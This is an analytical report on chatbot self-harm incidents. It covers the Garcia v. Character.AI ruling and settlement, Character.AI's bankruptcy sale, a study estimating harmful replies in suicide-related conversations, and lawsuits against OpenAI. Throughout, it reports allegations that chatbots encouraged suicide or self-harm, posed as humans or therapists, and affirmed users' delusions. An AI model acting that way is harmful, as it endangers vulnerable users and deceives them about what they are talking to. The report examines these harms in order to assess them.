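| Negligence | Continues | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Failure to warn | Continues | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers |
| Unjust enrichment | Continues | Access to the app may not have been adequate payment for Sewell's data |
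| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous, and any such conduct was aimed at Sewell rather than his mother |

Conway also let the claim of deceptive trade practices proceed. She dismissed Alphabet from the suit but kept Google in it, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her finding that Google's alleged "considerable level of involvement" supported this theory. She also allowed a claim of knowing assistance against Google. Google employees had warned in 2021, before the founders left, that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text. Goldman objected that the court could not yet consider anything Google or Character.AI had done since then to address the concern. The objection is fair, and a later stage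 of the case could have tested it.

#### Why the app could be a product

Product liability lets an injured person sue over a defective product, and it usually applies to physical goods. Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. Courts had split over online platforms, and the law firm Winston & Strawn noted that decisions on AI chatbots were only starting to appear. Conway therefore ruled that Garcia could sue over defects in the app's design, such as the missing age checks and reporting tools, but not over the "ideas or expressions within the app".

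Goldman called this division illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because its design is part of the developer's expression. The objection is strongest against the allegation that bots claimed to be human, a design choice that reached Sewell only as words. It is weaker against the missing age check, which a court can describe without reading any messages. But Garcia would still have had to show that the missing check led to the death, which would have brought the conversations back into the case.

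#### Why the judge did not treat the output as speech

The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred the whole suit. They relied on users' right to receive speech rather than their own right to publish it. They compared the bots to computer-controlled video game characters and to people on social media, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Courts have given First Amendment protection to interactions with both.

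Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, generates a chatbot's replies.) Legal Newsline reported that she also suggested the output might differ from books, films and video games.

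The court declined to decide the question, and Akin's headline makes the ruling sound more final than it was. Free-speech advocates still disliked it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the US free-speech group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and reports the company's argument that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. Goldman thought that doubting whether strings of words are speech was plainly wrong, and that the real question was who is speaking.

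Goldman is right that this is the harder question, but the defendants had chosen an argument that avoided it. A company that claims the bot's words as its own speech gains a stronger constitutional defence but may find it harder to deny responsibility for those words in other cases, such as defamation. Conway's reluctance to settle the matter on those arguments was reasonable, even if her wording was poor.

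### Settlement and dismissal

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had gone through mediation and agreed in principle to settle. Families in other suits settled too, and CNN counts five cases, including Garcia's. Moen quotes a notice in a New York case that describes a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants" that a California probate court approved in July 2026.

On 15 October 2026 the plaintiffs in Garcia's case dismissed it with prejudice, which means they cannot file it again. The Texas case ended the same way six days later, and the Peralta case also closed that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket.

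A settlement is weak evidence of whether an allegation is true. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial over a child's death would be expensive and damaging even if it won. The family also has reasons to accept, such as ending the case sooner. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell which reasons mattered most.

No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it contributed to Sewell's death. Nobody tested the complete chat logs or questioned experts about his mental health at trial. Google's responsibility and the status of the bot's words also remain undecided. Other judges can still cite Conway's order, but it does not bind them, and no appeals court reviewed it. As of late October 2026, according to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The entry for Incident 826 will therefore probably always have to include the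 word "allegedly".

### Changes to the app

Character.AI made its first major changes in October 2024, when it announced protections for minors and suicide-prevention resources, including pop-up messages that direct users to help. Chai had added a similar message in March 2023, so Character.AI could have done the same before Sewell opened his account and well before Juliana did. This is perhaps the strongest criticism of Character.AI, because it does not require proof that the app caused either death.

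A year later, in October 2025, the company went much further and announced that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its bots, though they could still create stories and videos. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its steps "extraordinary" and in many respects "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 it set out further measures, including more help for users who mention self-harm or suicide, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users.

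The 2025 restriction addressed the alleged harm more directly than a pop-up could, since it removed the long conversations in which a child might become dependent. There seems to be no public evidence of how well it worked. A useful test would measure how many minors still reached the open-ended chats, for instance with a false age, and whether the app responded properly when users mentioned suicide. State attorneys general were still asking for age checks in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Their request shows that regulators were not satisfied, but it does not measure the restriction's effect.

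### Bankruptcy and sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if no suitable buyer appeared.

Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's financial trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that the news site 404 Media took from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million in 2025, and an average of about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. The company would have lost money even without the lawsuits. Koebler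 (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, similarly reports that the filings partly blame legal costs but describe a business that was unsustainable without them. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove that litigation can close a chatbot company.

The sale then became a dispute about children's privacy. Kentucky had already filed a complaint against the company, and on 14 October a coalition of states told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address safety and privacy. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced Massachusetts's request the same day.

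In November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created one day earlier, as the first bidder for the platform, at $10 million in cash. It asked the court to keep the firm's financial backer secret. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the assets included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, along with risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, asking the court to reject the terms or, at a minimum, to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data.

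Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a higher bid. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement of 2 December, values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate $20 million deal that includes a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both deals still need court approval, which the judge is due to consider on 7 and 8 December 2026.

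Under the announced terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts of users under 18. This meets part of the states' demand, but it may not protect someone who confided in a bot at 15 and has since turned 18. The states had asked for protection of chats "created when they were minors", which would include that person's. The company is also seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to a court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, a family with an unsettled claim would generally have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, while the app continues under its new owner.

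## What the entries show about deployment safety, and how they have been used

The AIID has many more entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025 than for 2024. Chatbots may have become more dangerous, more people may have used them, or journalists and editors may have paid closer attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. McGregor, the database's executive director, is a co-author.

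The study examined the number of conversations each year in which a person in the United States sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AIID for matching entries and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

### What the 12 entries were

Both matches for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three were safety tests in which researchers had drawn harmful replies from chatbots. The other three were composite narratives, meaning single entries that describe a pattern or a statistic covering many people. The study does not give their incident numbers, but its descriptions fit these three:

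- Incident 951, the AI Incident Database's *Character.AI Chatbots Allegedly Impersonating Licensed Therapists and Encouraging Harmful Behaviors*, which covers a warning from the American Psychological Association to federal regulators;
- Incident 1253, the AI Incident Database's *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, which covers OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis each week;
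- Incident 975, the AI Incident Database's *At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots, Including Jailbroken Models, Allegedly Promote Eating Disorders*, which covers a survey of chatbot characters by the research firm Graphika.

Mengesha and colleagues also used the language model to estimate how many harms each entry contained. The total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, an increase they attribute to the OpenAI estimates and the Graphika survey.

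Neither figure should have counted. The 10,000 probably came from the title of Incident 975, which misdescribes the survey. According to CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), the only report under the entry, the 10,000 were bots presented as sexualised minors. Graphika's *Character Flaws* confirms this and separately discusses bots that promote self-harm. The 10,000 is also a number of bots, while the study's question was about conversations. The figure from Incident 1253 is the number of users who showed signs of distress, many of whom may have received a good reply.

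Incident 951 causes a smaller problem. It is a match for 2025, but its description mentions the suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida, evidently Sewell Setzer, who died in 2024.

Even the plain count of entries is too small to show a trend under the study's own rules. The search tool is meant to abstain if either year has fewer than three matches, and 2024 had two. Mengesha and colleagues nonetheless describe the database figures as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate.

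They ran a similar search on the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. AIM collects and classifies news reports automatically, and at the time it held about ten times as many records as the AIID.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIID, all matches | 2 | 12 |
| AIID, individual cases only | 2 | 6 |
| OECD AIM, all matches | 8 | 77 |
| OECD AIM, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |

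The researchers removed most of the 77 as duplicates or composite narratives. AIM processes news in rolling four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first coverage can become a new incident. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, has at least three AIM entries. The first, OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025), covers the lawsuit. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), from November, adds the company's denial. OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) covers his mother's campaign for new laws. Another entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), is a composite that includes an opinion article.

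The machine-written text is also less cautious than the AIID's. The 2026 entry on Raine states that use of ChatGPT "directly led to" his suicide, which no court has found. The AIID has one entry for his death, with "allegedly" in the title. The AIID's human editors are slow, but their record on this subject is more usable.

### From counts to a rate

Most harmful conversations never reach the news, so Mengesha and colleagues treated the database counts as a minimum and built their main estimate from other data. The key figure is OpenAI's estimate, from October 2025, that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The calculation has four steps:

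1. Estimate how many people in the United States use any chatbot each week, from ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users who are American (about 18%) and its share of traffic to AI sites. The result rises from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. Take 0.15% of these users each week and count one conversation for each. This gives the exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred.
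3. Take the share of undesired replies from OpenAI's tests of its models. The study uses about 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, after an update to it.
4. Multiply the two for each month and add up the months.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
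| Those with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Rate | 60% | 33% | 0.55 times |

By these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but total harm grew because use rose faster than the failure rate fell. The study calls this pattern "mitigating" and recommends close monitoring.

The yearly figures hide how much the estimate changed within 2025. Worked month by month, the same inputs give roughly 130,000 harmful conversations in January 2024, some 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. The estimate therefore shows 19 months with no improvement, then a sudden drop when OpenAI changed its model. It depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI's test results apply to real conversations and to other companies' chatbots.

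#### Do the test results carry over?

The failure rates come from conversations OpenAI calls "challenging", which are harder than most. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers the October update, warns that the company's test error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If the true failure rate in 2024 was 6% rather than 60%, the total for that year would be 240,000 conversations instead of 2.4 million, so the absolute numbers are not very reliable.

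The trend is more reliable, because an error that inflates both years equally cancels out. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives it some support, estimating that the October update cut replies falling short of the company's mental health standards by 65% in real traffic, close to the study's fall from 20% to 8%. But this is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, and the study has no such check on the larger fall in August, from 60% to 20%.

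OpenAI's measure also doesn't quite fit the study's purpose. A reply can fall short of the company's standards without encouraging self-harm, but a conversation may contain hundreds of replies, and one dangerous reply may be enough to make it harmful. The study notes that models behave worse in long conversations, where most of the alleged harm in the lawsuits occurred.

Applying ChatGPT's results to every platform is the weakest assumption. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption covers a growing part of the total. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI had 45 million monthly users in 2025, many of them teenagers, and its characters were designed to be agreeable. There is no obvious reason its bots would have improved when OpenAI updated GPT-5. If only ChatGPT improved and all other chatbots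 stayed at 60%, the 2025 total would be a little over 5 million and the rate above 40%. The rate would still have fallen, but by much less.

The 0.15% figure has a similar weakness, since the study applies one estimate from late 2025 to every company over two years. The figure also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the study's question includes anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts, so the true exposure is probably larger.

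Mengesha and colleagues give their classification a 58.6% chance of being right, with 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating", meaning that the rate had risen. These probabilities come from a simulation in which each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The researchers chose those margins by rough judgement, so the decimal places mean little. They also varied harm and exposure independently, even though they had calculated one from the other, so some runs must contain more harmful conversations than total conversations.

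The evidence supports a probability not far above one half. The study gives a good reason not to infer six times the danger from six times as many entries. It offers much weaker evidence that chatbots in general became safer, and no evidence that they were safe.

### What news-based records miss

An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with AI, keeps a record and tells others, and an editor or a program then picks up the story. Mengesha and colleagues argue that these requirements favour sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers with the means to be heard. A slow loss of sleep, friends or work usually goes unrecorded, unlike a teenager's death followed by a lawsuit.

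Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI of all kinds. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and only 47 from the AIID. Two members of the team labelled each incident with the harm to the child, any wider harm to society and the one failure most directly involved.

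Harms to dignity and identity, mostly sexualised images, were the largest group of harms to individual children, with 475 incidents. Psychological harms came next with 409, including 69 cases of self-harm. The researchers attributed 779 incidents to how people and organisations deployed or governed a system, 297 to misuse and 196 to faults in the model's behaviour. They classed 146 incidents, including Sewell Setzer's death, as mainly failures of overreliance or misleadingly human design.

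Their comment on that case is directly relevant to how companies test chatbots before release. Months of conversation can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a safety rule, so a test that grades replies one at a time can miss the danger. They recommend testing whole sessions and requiring apps to act on signs of self-harm. OpenAI has since moved in this direction with "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise warning signs that build up within and across conversations.

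Jiao and colleagues' counts are less reliable than their argument. The two coders' agreement on failures scored 0.67, below the 0.80 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional. They excluded duplicates, but 86% of their material came from the monitor in which Mengesha's team found many duplicates. The coding also has odd effects. For example, Setzer's death counts as a physical harm, so it is missing from the 69 cases of self-harm. None of the accounts came directly from a child; all came through journalists, lawyers, regulators or companies.

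*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) used accounts that did not come from press reports. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected them through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at King's College London analysed 185 reports, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had affirmed the beliefs. More than half of the 185 reports mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a relationship breakdown and about a sixth mentioned a lost job. Four described a death by suicide.

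The people in these reports differ greatly from those in the best-known AIID entries. The median age in the reports was 35, only 13 people were under 18, and most had survived. An adult who lost a job and a marriage after months of delusional conversation would rarely make the news, so someone who learned about chatbot harm only from the AIID could easily think of it as a problem of teenage suicide.

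The 185 reports cannot show how common these harms are. People chose to submit them, nobody verified them, and a support group for chatbot harm attracts people who already blame a chatbot. Two of the researchers had OpenAI funding for other work, and the head of the support group is a co-author. Morrin and colleagues describe the findings as early warning signs and make no claim about causes. Such warnings are useful, and the AIID could also provide them through its variants, though its entry on Raine lists none.

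### The lawsuits against OpenAI and their entries

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). His parents alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and become his "suicide coach". According to the OECD entry from November, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had repeatedly encouraged him to seek help.

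Incident 1192 in the AI Incident Database is *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* (2025). One report under it describes an amended complaint, which alleges that OpenAI twice loosened ChatGPT's rules on discussing suicide in the year before the teenager died. This is probably the entry's most important allegation for deployment safety, because internal documents could confirm or refute it.

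Some of the entry's fields are poorly filled in. It lists ChatGPT among its own developers, and it gives a statement on how OpenAI approaches mental health lawsuits as the company's response, though that isn't really a concrete action. The plans reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) would fit better. A week after the suit, OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations to a more careful model and strengthen protections for teenagers.

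Incident 1259, the AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT Allegedly Encouraged 23-Year-Old Texas User's Suicide During Extended Conversations* (2025), contains a worse mistake. It lists Zane Shamblin, the user who died, as the deployer, so anyone sorting incidents by the organisation responsible would find his name instead of OpenAI's.

By January 2026, at least eight suits claimed that ChatGPT had contributed to a death, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced a suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who it says had no history of mental health problems. He appears to be the boy in Incident 1783, which the database's *Emotionally vulnerable individuals* page places in Lebanon.

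On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also object to its collection of children's data. A claim about misleading statements is easier to prove than a claim about a death, because the state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew.

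Florida had made similar claims in a suit in June. The AIID files that suit under Incident 1253, the composite entry on OpenAI's user estimates. None of the entry's four reports covers the October suits. Florida's suit is hard to find under an entry about a statistic, and it arguably merits its own entry because it alleges a variety of harms.

### Laws, inquiries and reporting duties

These deaths have influenced policy. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, campaigned for California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, to refer users in crisis to help, and to regularly remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. Maria Raine has since pressed the state for stricter rules, according to the OECD entry of April 2026.

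The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, 16 days after the Raines sued. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the chatbots' effects on children. The timing suggests that the publicity influenced the agency, but it had probably begun preparing the orders before the suit.

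The database's influence is much harder to find. Editors created the Raine entry on the day of the lawsuit and the Shamblin entry after his parents had sued, so neither entry could have prompted the litigation. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given at a Senate hearing in September 2025, presents surveys and safety tests by the children's media group Common Sense Media. There seems to be no public evidence that the legislators who wrote the California law, the Federal Trade Commission or the suing states relied on an AIID entry. They may have consulted one without saying so, but they also had access to the families, the court papers and newspaper reports.

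The documented users of the entries are researchers. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk, and one interviewee suggested that lawyers might cite classifications like the study's in court. That use is still only a hope, and the problems with the 2025 harm count show why a court should be careful with such evidence.

Better data would have to come from the companies, but existing reporting duties miss most chatbot harms. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, a category that generally leaves out companion apps. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents, so a death linked to ChatGPT could qualify. But nobody has to publish or combine the reports. Mengesha and colleagues also note that the definition of "serious" excludes many harms that most people would call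 serious.

California's Senate Bill 53, a separate law on advanced AI, applies to a few developers and covers catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model. It does not cover the suicide of a single user. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027.

Senate Bill 243 comes closer to what researchers need by requiring operators of companion chatbots, from July 2027, to tell the state each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. These counts could replace some of the guesswork in the 0.15% estimate. But they will not measure how often a chatbot failed, and they could make a bad chatbot look good, because an app that misses a user's distress makes no referral and so would report fewer referrals than an app that detects it.
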